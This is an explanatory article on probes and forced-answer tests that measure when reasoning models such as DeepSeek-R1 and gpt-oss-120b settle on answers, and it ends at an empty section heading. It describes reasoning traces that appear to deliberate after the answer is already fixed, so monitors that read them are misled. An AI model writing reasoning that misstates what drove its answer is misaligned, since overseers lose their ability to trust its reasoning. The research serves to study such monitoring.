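# When a reasoning model settles on its answer: hidden-state probes in open models and early-answering tests in closed ones

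## What can be seen inside open and closed reasoning models

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it replies to the user. This working is called the reasoning trace, the chain of thought or the model's thinking. It can run to many pages and include a restatement of the question, an attempt, a check and a change of mind. Researchers have begun to ask how much of the trace affects the answer. In some experiments, they could predict a model's eventual answer from its internal computations many steps before the trace reached it.

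How outsiders can test when a model settles on its answer depends on how the model is released. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, run it, and record everything it computes. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-6, only through a service that returns replies, usually without the raw reasoning trace.

### How a model produces a trace

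A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the string and repeats. Each round is a forward pass. The Gemini Team at Google (2025) report in *Gemini 2.5* that their reasoning models can spend tens of thousands of forward passes in a "thinking" stage before they respond, whereas earlier Gemini models answered immediately. The model produces the text of this stage, called the trace, in the same way as the reply. It eventually emits a marker that closes the trace, then continues drawing tokens for the reply with the whole trace as part of its input.

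The difference from older models lies in training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and the reward goes mostly to correct final answers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, point out a consequence: such a reward does little to discourage long traces, or to encourage a model to state its answer as soon as it has one. (They add that real reward schemes, DeepSeek-R1's included, are more elaborate than this.)

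In a forward pass, each layer of the model takes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes a revised vector to the next layer. Each of these vectors is a hidden state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A trace of 10,000 tokens therefore produces 320,000 hidden states. The model turns only the last layer's states into next-token probabilities. The other states may hold information that has not yet reached the text and may never reach it.

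### How a probe works, and how to score one

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. An answer probe predicts the model's final answer, and a correctness probe predicts whether that answer is, or will be, right.

To build an answer probe, Boppana and colleagues ran their models on 5,280 four-option questions from MMLU-Redux 2.0, a cleaned-up version of a standard general-knowledge test. They recorded the hidden states at every layer and token, and labeled each reasoning trace with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They then trained one probe per layer on opening stretches of the traces, varying the length at random so that the probe could not rely on seeing the end, and tested it on 528 held-out questions.

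The simplest probe is linear. For each of the four options k, it learns weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and computes a score wₖ · h + bₖ from a single hidden state h. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In this experiment, linear probes did little better than guessing, probably because the hidden state at an arbitrary token in a long trace rarely encodes the answer. An attention probe did much better. It also learns how much weight to give each token, combines the hidden states using those weights, and classifies the result.

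A probe has to be tested on questions that were not in its training data. If it were tested on new tokens from a trace it was trained on, it could identify the question and output the label it learned for it. Han and colleagues therefore split their data by question into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

The simplest score is accuracy, which is meaningful only when compared with chance. With four options, chance is 25%, but if the model answers C to 40% of the questions, a probe that always predicts C is right 40% of the time. Chance can also depend on the target. Han and colleagues asked their probe to predict an option that was wrong by construction, so they raised the chance level from 1/K to 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options, because a probe that had learned only to avoid the right option would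 score that much. They also trained on shuffled labels to measure the probe's score when there is nothing to learn, and planted an artificial signal to check that the probe could find one. The planted signal matters for any negative result, since a probe may find nothing because it is a bad probe.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a correctness probe. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer "right" is 90% accurate, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked right answer above a randomly picked wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does labeling every answer "right", and a perfect probe gets 1.

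A probe is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Good calibration is needed to stop a model once the probe's confidence passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues found that their best DeepSeek-R1 probes were close to well calibrated.

A good score on all these measures shows only that the information can be read from the hidden state. Han and colleagues, like the older literature on probing, distinguish this property, decodability, from selectivity (the score reflects the hidden state and not the probe's own capacity to memorize) and from causal relevance (changing the information changes what the model does). Accuracy on held-out questions does not measure causal relevance.

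### What open weights allow

Researchers can do far more with an open model than read its hidden states. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so they can cut a trace after any step and restart the model from there. They can then append an instruction to answer at once (forced answering) or let the model carry on, usually several times (free continuation). They can also see the next-token probabilities, so a forced answer can be a probability for each option instead of a single letter. Boppana and colleagues, for example, recorded the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D. Researchers can also overwrite hidden states in the middle of a run and see whether the answer changes, which directly tests whether those states are causally relevant.

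OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes access to the raw trace of the company's open gpt-oss models as meant for analysis and safety research, and advises against showing that trace to end users.

### What closed models show

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its closed models. Users can request a summary of the reasoning, and the response includes a count of the tokens spent on it. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which OpenAI wrote when o3 and o4-mini were current, gives safety as the reason for withholding the raw tokens.

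Similarly, Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, according to its *Thinking* as it stood in November 2026. Users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's thoughts. Summaries are weak evidence about timing because they may not preserve the point at which the trace first mentioned an option.

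Users have only coarse control over the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic describes its effort setting as soft guidance, and Google warns that Gemini 2.5 models may overshoot or undershoot a token budget. Providers enforce a hard cap on output, but reaching it doesn't make the model answer. OpenAI notes that a run can hit the limit before any visible text appears, and the user still pays for the reasoning.

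Switching reasoning off is possible on some models and not on others. Anthropic allows it for Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, and refuses it for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as an effort level for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In September 2026 Google offered no off switch for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it cautioned that the "minimal" level on other models does not guarantee that thinking is off. (Whether "off" means off even where a provider offers it is a separate dispute.)

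Restarting a closed model from the middle of its own trace is harder still. All three providers return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the user can include in a later request but cannot read or shorten. Anthropic requires users to send back the thinking from the latest turn unchanged. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject any request that supplies the opening words of the reply, an obvious way to force an answer. OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for GPT-6 while reasoning is on.

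Outsiders can run only a few early-answering tests on closed models. They can use truncation and forced answering if a model allows them or writes its reasoning in the visible reply. They can also use the with/without comparison, which asks a model the same question with reasoning on and with it off. Providers have the weights, so they can run on their own models any test that outsiders can run on open ones.

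### Five questions about one trace

Papers often use phrases such as "the model already knew" for several different claims. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A train leaves at 14:00, stops at a junction for 25 minutes and arrives at 16:30, having travelled 300 km. What was its average speed over the whole journey? The options are (A) 100 km/h, (B) 120 km/h, (C) 125 km/h and (D) 144 km/h. The correct answer is B, since 300 km in two and a half hours is 120 km/h.

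In this example, a trace has 20 steps. Step 2 works out the journey time, step 3 does the division and step 4 names B. The next steps check the arithmetic. Step 9 raises the possibility of leaving out the stop, which would give 144 km/h and option D. Step 12 goes back to the words "whole journey" and returns to B, and the last eight steps rule out the other options one at a time. A researcher cuts the trace at several points and runs three tests at each. All the figures are made up.

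| Trace cut after | Answer probe's top option | Forced answer | Ten free continuations end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (journey time) | B, 70% | C | 8 B, 2 D |
| Step 4 (names B) | B, 95% | B | 8 B, 2 D |
| Step 9 (doubt about the stop) | B, 60% | D | 7 B, 3 D |
| Step 12 (returns to B) | B, 97% | B | 10 B |
| Step 20 (end) | B, 99% | B | trace complete |

With reasoning off, the same model answers C.

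A probe can read the answer from the hidden states as early as step 2, before the trace has done the division, even though the forced answer at that point is C. This is possible because the probe learned to predict where traces end, and a trace that has the distance and the time is very likely to end at B. The probe may be forecasting the answer before there is any decision to detect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that early decodability does not imply that the model currently prefers the answer, or that a preference would survive further computation. The 95% at step 4 may have a different explanation, since Han and colleagues show that a probe can pick up the word a model is about to write, whatever it goes on to conclude.

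A researcher can force the answer out from step 4, but not at step 9. Forced answering measures what the model would reply if it had to stop at that point. Its weakness is that the inserted demand for an answer creates text unlike what the model produces by itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as one reason forced answers trailed their probes on smaller models.

If left to continue from step 2, the model usually reaches the answer anyway. It ends at B eight times in ten, although it cannot yet give B if made to answer at that point. Free continuation measures where the reasoning is heading, which can be fairly predictable while most of the work is still to come.

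In this example, the model could not reach B without any reasoning. If it had, even steps 1 to 4 might have been unnecessary. But a blind guess would be B a quarter of the time, so researchers need many questions or repeated samples.

The reasoning after step 4 can change the answer, although it did not in this run. Stopping at step 4 gives B, but two in ten continuations from that point end in D. Comparing only steps 4 and 20 would miss this, because both give B, and would make the last 16 steps look like padding.

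The commitment point is the earliest step from which the answer no longer changes. It needs a stated test because different tests can give different steps. In the table, forced answering puts it at step 12, while the answer probe, whose top option is B in every row, puts it at step 2. Only steps 13 to 20 are clearly post-hoc continuation, meaning text after the commitment point that has no effect on the answer. Definitions also vary. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* counts a run as committed once the directly elicited answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut, so a model that immediately settled on a wrong option and never changed it would not count as committed.

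With Claude Opus 5.5, an outsider could see almost none of this. The user would get the final answer (B), a bill for the tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. The user could not compare B with an answer given without reasoning, because that model's reasoning cannot be turned off.

### Why this matters to people who read traces

Developers and safety researchers read traces, or have another model read them, to catch flawed logic or bad intentions before they do harm. Such a monitor can use only the text. Boppana and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Their probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. Someone reading that trace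 to judge how unsure the model was, or what decided its answer, would probably be misled.

How much a monitor can learn from a trace depends on which of the five questions has been answered. If a model gives the same answer with reasoning off, the trace is poor evidence of how it got there. If the model fails without reasoning and its forced answers improve step by step, the text probably contributes to the answer, and a monitor can follow that contribution. A probe result without forced answers or continuations does not settle which case applies. An operator who wants to save money by stopping traces early faces the same problem, since in the train example stopping at step 4 is harmless but stopping at step 9 turns a right answer into a wrong one.

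## Probes that predict whether the answer will be right

Stopping a trace early is safe only if the answer it has already reached is correct, and a correctness probe estimates whether it is. Researchers have trained these probes at every stage of a trace, from before the first token to just after an answer appears. Scores are often high even at the earliest stages, but a probe can also score high by telling easy questions from hard ones. This weakens the case for some researchers' conclusion that the model represents early on whether it will solve a problem.

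### Answers already on the page

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested six open reasoning models. Five were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output), and the sixth was QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a much harder competition for American high-school students) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

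A long trace often contains several answers, so the researchers first cut each trace into chunks with one answer each. They split the text at blank lines and began a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk, if it had one, and compared it with the correct answer. Any chunk without an answer was merged into the nearest chunk that had one. In the train example, steps 1 to 8 would probably become a chunk labeled right (answer B), steps 9 to 11 a chunk labeled wrong (answer D), and steps 12 to 20 another chunk labeled right.

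The probe reads one hidden state per chunk, from the last layer at the chunk's last token, and outputs the probability that the chunk's answer is right. The researchers allowed the probe a small hidden layer, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, their search over settings ended with a plain linear probe. For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters (8B), the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic. For a distilled Qwen 32B, it was above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

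Zhang and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They grouped the probe's predictions by probability and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that were right. On MATH, the probe for the 8B Llama model had an ECE of 0.03, an average gap of three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe all their ECEs as below 0.1, but three of the 24 were 0.13 or 0.14.

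The researchers also tested each of the 8B model's probes on datasets that the probe was not trained on. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets.

| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
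| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well, but its probabilities were off by 28 points on average. The probe was probably too confident, because 77% of the model's answers were right in the MATH training data and only 35% were right in the AIME data. A stopping threshold chosen on MATH would therefore be unreliable on AIME.

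On MATH, Zhang and colleagues ended each trace at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above a threshold. Without early stopping, the 8B model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers got about 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

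These savings show that much of the text after a good answer was unnecessary on these problems. The probe read hidden states computed after the model wrote the answer, so the savings don't show that the model had settled on it before writing it.

In *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined when the signal appears. They ran a distilled 7B DeepSeek-R1 on 500 MATH problems, extracted the model's current answer at every paragraph, and labeled the paragraph by whether that answer was correct. A linear probe separated correct from incorrect paragraphs with an AUROC of 0.945, and a small neural network reached 0.983. The probability the model assigned to its next token, a common stand-in for confidence, reached only 0.563.

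They then defined a stability index, the earliest step after which the current answer is correct in at least half of the remaining steps. Of the 500 problems, 264 have one. The probe's average score rose from 0.113 one step before the index to 0.564 at the index, while the next-token probability fell only slightly, from 0.875 to 0.855.

There are several reasons to be careful with this jump. The index covers only traces that settle on the correct answer, so it excludes cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. Taken literally, the definition can also pick a step well before the right answer appears. If a 20-step trace is wrong up to step 12 and right from step 13 on, eight of the 16 steps after step 4 are right, so the index is step 4. The worked examples suggest that Ge and colleagues also required the step itself to be right. If so, the index marks the step where the label changes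 from wrong to right, and any accurate probe has to jump there. The researchers also computed the jump on the 500 problems they used to train the probe, which may exaggerate it.

Ge and colleagues then shifted the hidden states during reasoning along a direction derived from the stability index. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on 500 MATH test problems from 89.8% to 94.2%. A random direction raised it to 92.4%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on using their direction.

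Next-token probability is also a weak baseline for a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a classifier that saw only the text of the trace. The classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checked itself or backtracked, where the final answer appeared and how long the sentences were. On hard math problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller for both models. Someone who can read the trace can apparently predict correctness almost as well without activations. This is little help to outsiders studying closed models, because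 they usually can't see the trace either.

### Before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signal appears before the model finishes writing an answer. They labeled every paragraph in a chunk according to whether the next answer would be right, and trained a new probe for the 8B Llama model on MATH. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the chunk, and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. These accuracies mean little by themselves, since 77% of the chunks in the training data had right answers, but the AUROC also rose toward the end of the chunk.

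Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, probed even earlier, at the last token of the prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are ordinary instruction-tuned models rather than reasoning models and worked step by step because they were prompted to. For each model and each of three math datasets, the researchers collected 10,000 training and 1,000 test questions. The model's worked solution was right on half of them, so guessing scores 50%.

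Before Llama had written any tokens, the probe's accuracy ranged from 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to 76.4% on Olympiad problems. As a control, the researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the prompt text alone. BERT did worse in all six cases, but sometimes not by much. It reached 69.1% on Llama's Olympiad problems, and on one of the Mistral sets it got 65.5%, compared with the probe's 67.1%.

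Giving the probe more of the solution often did not improve its accuracy. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe was 76.4% accurate before the first token and 75.9% accurate after the complete solution, though on AQuA its accuracy rose from 60% to 69.4%. Afzal and colleagues interpret the flat result as a sign that the model encodes key information early. But a flat result would also be expected if the probe detects how hard the question is, since difficulty doesn't change as the solution unfolds.

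David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed the reasoning model Qwen3-8B after 4 tokens, 8 tokens and so on up to 512 to predict whether its answer would be right. The questions were 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, of which the model solved 85.1% and 32.1% respectively. The probe's AUROC was already 0.84 after four reasoning tokens, when the model can hardly have worked anything out.

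The score fell at later positions, which David explains as a selection artifact. A trace can supply a hidden state at token 256 only if it is still running at token 256, and by then the model has finished most of the easy questions. The sample shrank from 1,500 traces at token 4 to 566 at token 512, and those left came mostly from hard problems that the model got wrong. The probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy problems alone and within the hard ones alone. The experiment also capped every trace at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Some of the answers counted as wrong probably came from traces that hit the cap, so the probe may have partly predicted length.

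Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) report a much lower figure in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They ran a distilled 7B DeepSeek-R1 on 200 AIME problems and read its hidden states after 150 tokens. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.608. Their probe predicted whether the trace would end within 10,000 tokens, not whether the answer would be right, but the two nearly coincided here. Of the traces that ended, 90.3% were right, compared with 6.6% of those that didn't.

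Even 0.608 is probably an overestimate. It is the best result from 28 layers, and the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so a probe that had learned nothing would still tend to score a little above chance. In a separate test at nine positions within the first 300 tokens, their probes beat a baseline built from repetition and next-token uncertainty by 0.035 on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). But 200 traces are few for a probe with 3,584 inputs, and a larger sample might have revealed a stronger signal.

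### What difficulty alone can score

Suppose a model takes a test with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It has 600 right answers (450 easy, 150 hard) and 400 wrong ones (50 easy, 350 hard). Suppose also that a probe detects only difficulty, and assigns a 0.9 probability of a right answer to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one.

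AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. The probe ranks a pair correctly when the right answer belongs to an easy question and the wrong answer to a hard one, which is the case for 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs. In another 75,000 pairs both questions are easy or both are hard, so the scores tie and each pair counts half. The AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000, or about 0.81.

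This probe has no information about the answer, or even about the attempt. It is still perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it rates at 0.9 are right. It would also be useful for early stopping, accepting the first answer to an easy question and letting the model keep working on a hard one. A high AUROC, good calibration and saved tokens are therefore not enough, even together, to show that a model knows its answer is right.

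David's test is close to this example. The same calculation with 85.1% and 32.1% gives an AUROC of 0.77 for a probe that only detects which group a problem belongs to, so difficulty could account for most of the 0.84. David also reports scores within each group after four tokens, 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Both are well above chance, but each group combines two of MATH's five difficulty levels and several topics, so the probe could still be separating easier problems from harder ones.

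Oladri and colleagues argue that difficulty explains little of their result. AIME problems generally get harder from number 1 to number 15, and a problem's number accounted for less than 19% of the variance in whether a trace ended. Yet problem number still predicts whether a trace ends better than their probe does. In their first run on the same 200 problems, 18 of the 59 traces on problems 11 to 15 ended, compared with 95 of the other 141. On those figures, a score based only on whether a problem is one of the last five would have an AUROC of 0.66.

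*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict a problem's difficulty from hidden states, both at the end of the prompt and during the solution, even after correcting for trace length. On Codeforces programming problems, the best probes during the solution explained 22% to 37% of the variance in difficulty for reasoning models.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

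To separate difficulty from knowledge of the answer, researchers can run the model many times on the same question, with random sampling, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. They then check whether the probe scores the successful attempts above the failed ones. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

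Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this comparison relates to the usual AUROC, which pools all questions:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. David's design has one attempt per question, so λ is zero and the pooled score only compares attempts at different questions. Zhang and colleagues have several answers per question, but their MATH test for the 8B Llama model had 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, so nearly all the pairs come from different problems.

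Controlling for problem difficulty makes a large difference. On 192,000 publicly available DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Bulut found that a score based only on difficulty, without the trace, reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt an early-token probe that appears to be David's, since it has the same four-token starting point and ten positions. After four tokens, the rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Within problems, it did no better than chance at any of the ten positions. Another probe, trained specifically to distinguish attempts at the same problem, detected only a small signal, concentrated in three problems.

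Bulut allows that hidden states may carry information about a particular attempt at intermediate answers, which is where Zhang and colleagues placed their main probe. A state computed just after an answer could well reflect whether that answer is right. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem in Zhang and colleagues' existing chunks would test this directly.

Repeated attempts also show that a correctness score is a poor guide to what happened in a trace. Subhnil and colleagues restarted their models from successive points of each wrong trace to see whether they could still reach a right answer. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. Some traces remained recoverable throughout, and others only until one particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. The correctness probe on Qwen3-8B still rated 81% of the traces ruined by one such step as more likely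 right than wrong, compared with 47% of the traces that remained recoverable.

Even a probe that passed the within-question test would not show that the model has the answer. A promising attempt may have chosen a good method and still have all the arithmetic to do. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama 30% of the way through its solutions and told it to answer immediately if it already knew the answer. On the Olympiad problems, where their probe had predicted success best, the early answer matched the model's eventual one in only 21 of 100 cases. It was correct in 18, compared with 19 when the model did no step-by-step reasoning. The interruption was disruptive, since even 99% of the way through a solution only 57 of 100 answers matched. The figure of 21 is therefore probably an underestimate of how often the model had worked out its eventual answer by the 30% point, but it does not support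 the idea that the model already had the answer when the probe could predict success.

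## Reading the answer early in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b

A correctness probe estimates whether an answer is right, but it doesn't predict which answer the model will give. Boppana and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire and Harvard, trained probes to predict the answer itself. They also forced early answers from the same traces and had a second language model read the text, which allows a direct comparison between a test that uses activations and one that uses only the model's output.

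The main models were DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high effort setting. Both answered four-option questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall of facts. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers trained their probes only on MMLU traces, then tested them on 157 GPQA questions and 528 held-out MMLU questions. When they compared methods, they counted a prediction as accurate if it matched the model's final option.

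### Why one token was not enough

An attention probe has one learned vector q, which sets how much each token counts, and one learned vector wₖ for each option k. If an opening stretch of a trace has T tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_T at the probe's layer, then

weight of token t: αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · h_T))

score of option k: zₖ = wₖ · (α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T)

Suppose a stretch has three tokens, and q · h is 0 for the first two and 4 for the third. The weights are then about 2%, 2% and 96%, so the probe's prediction depends almost entirely on the third token. In the same way, a probe can rely on the few tokens in a long trace that carry information about the answer, wherever they are.

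A linear probe reads only the token the trace has reached, which may be a comma or the word "the". On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the best linear probe was 31.9% accurate and the best attention probe 88.0%, where Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28%. The linear probe may have been at a disadvantage because it used the training settings that worked best for the attention probe. Linear probes in the correctness studies did well with a single token, but the researchers chose that token, usually the last one of a paragraph or of a worked answer.

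A probe could in principle work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. In a check for this, the same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%. This is weak evidence, because with random labels there is nothing to work out. The probe's size is better evidence, since with four options it consists of just five vectors, which leaves little room for solving exam questions.

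The 88% is an average over every position in the trace, including the end, where the text has usually named the answer, so by itself it does not show how early the probe could predict the answer. But the probe's accuracy over the first half of the trace must average at least 76%, because even a perfect second half could not otherwise bring the overall figure to 88%. The results by position show that the best probes beat chance even earlier, while DeepSeek-R1 was still processing the question.

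The design comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' 2025 study of sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into interpretable features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders over ordinary probes shrank once those probes could pool tokens in this way. A probe's result can thus depend as much on how it combines tokens as on what the hidden states contain, so a single-token probe's failure to find the answer is weak evidence that the hidden states lack it.

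### Forcing an answer, and reading the text

The prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason first and then reply in a fixed format with one field, "answer", containing a letter. To force an early answer, Boppana and colleagues cut the trace after a given step, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, and wrote the start of the reply, up to the letter. They then rescaled the next-token probabilities of the four letters to add up to one.

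Forced answering is a fairly gentle way to interrupt a model, since the inserted text is the start of the reply it was going to write anyway. The abrupt end of the reasoning is still unusual. Forced answering also has an advantage over a probe that reads one layer, because the model can use all its layers and a few extra forward passes to combine what it has computed so far.

For the text-only reading, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor. Given the question and the trace up to a certain step, it had to identify which option the reasoning model had committed to, or reply "N/A" rather than guess if the text did not yet show this. The instructions were to look for phrases such as "this is unlikely" and not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it. If "N/A" had not been allowed, Gemini might have answered the exam question from its own knowledge.

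The "N/A" option also makes the comparison somewhat unequal. The probe and the forced answer always give an answer, even when they favor it only slightly, whereas the monitor can respond "N/A" until the text clearly indicates one. Some of the monitor's delay therefore comes from its instructions. A monitor that had to guess at every step would probably do better, especially on MMLU, where a reader who knows the subject can often guess the answer from the question alone.

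### Recall questions and multi-step questions

On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers predicted both models' final answers far better than chance from the first reasoning steps. The monitor started well behind but caught up quickly. On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues interpret the contrast between MMLU and GPQA as a difference between questions the model can answer from memory and questions it has to work through.

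They call the gap in accuracy between the monitor and either of the other two methods "performativity". To compare datasets with a single number, they used the slopes of the accuracy curves. They divided each trace into bins of 5% of its length, fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy, subtracted the monitor's slope from the probe's in each bin, and averaged the result:

performativity rate = | average slope of probe − average slope of monitor |

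The same formula works for forced answers. If the researchers took the absolute value after averaging, the rate is the difference between the rise in the monitor's accuracy and the rise in the probe's, because the average slope of a quadratic over evenly spaced bins equals its total rise from start to finish. For example, if the probe goes from 80% to 98% (18 points) and the monitor from 35% to 95% (60 points), the rate is 0.42.

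| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1 the contrast is very large. On GPQA the text revealed the answer at almost exactly the rate at which it became available to the probe and to forced answering. The difference between these rates was therefore near zero, but it would also be zero if a probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor from start to finish. On GPQA the probes and forced answers did stay somewhat ahead.

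The low GPQA scores could partly reflect a weak probe, since it was trained only on MMLU. Its average accuracy on GPQA was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions hardly changed either model's score, though that may have been too few to fix a poor probe. Forced answering is more convincing here because it needs no training, and it gave DeepSeek-R1 nearly the same GPQA rate, 0.010.

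The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b. Its rates on GPQA are about half those on MMLU, so it is hard to say that its text keeps pace with the answer on GPQA. Poor transfer of the probe can't be the only reason, because the forced answers also show the weaker contrast. Shorter traces may contribute, since they give the curves fewer steps to fit. The model may also reason differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of reasoning traces, reports that on two sets of math problems, gpt-oss-120b's traces were structured very differently from DeepSeek-R1's.

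Early settling was also far from universal on MMLU, even though the test mostly asks for facts. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe gave its top option at least 90% throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%) and 124 of 514 gpt-oss-120b traces (24%).

MMLU and GPQA differ in more than the number of reasoning steps they require. GPQA is also harder, covers fewer subjects and is newer, so its questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Comparing the two tests can't separate these explanations, and "recall against multi-step reasoning" is the researchers' interpretation of the difference in results.

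### Where forcing agrees with the probe

Forced answering is the closest thing to a probe that outsiders could conceivably run on a closed model. Researchers can test whether it can stand in for a probe only on open models, where they can run both. In the table above, the probe results and the forced answers each show that, for both large models, the answer was available ahead of the text much more on MMLU than on GPQA.

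The agreement also strengthens the probe result, because a forced answer comes from the model's own output layer. If the model gives its eventual answer when forced to respond after a few steps, it can already use the information at that point. Neither method shows that the remaining reasoning could not have changed the answer. Testing that requires letting the model continue freely from the same point.

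When the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer was more often right, though this advantage shrank as the trace went on. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, the probe was more often right. On GPQA, the forced answer was more often right for both models, which for gpt-oss-120b may again reflect how badly the MMLU probe transferred. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA traces, both methods were wrong on 40% of questions, so at least one was right on 60%. If each method had been right only 25% of the time, as expected by chance, that figure could not have exceeded 50%. At least one method was therefore already above chance at the start of the trace, even on the hard test.

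This test needs letter probabilities and the ability to insert text, which closed models mostly don't offer. The probabilities matter less, because a single letter for each question is enough to calculate accuracy. Without the inserted text, there is no forced answer to compare.

### Smaller models, and forced answers that fell behind

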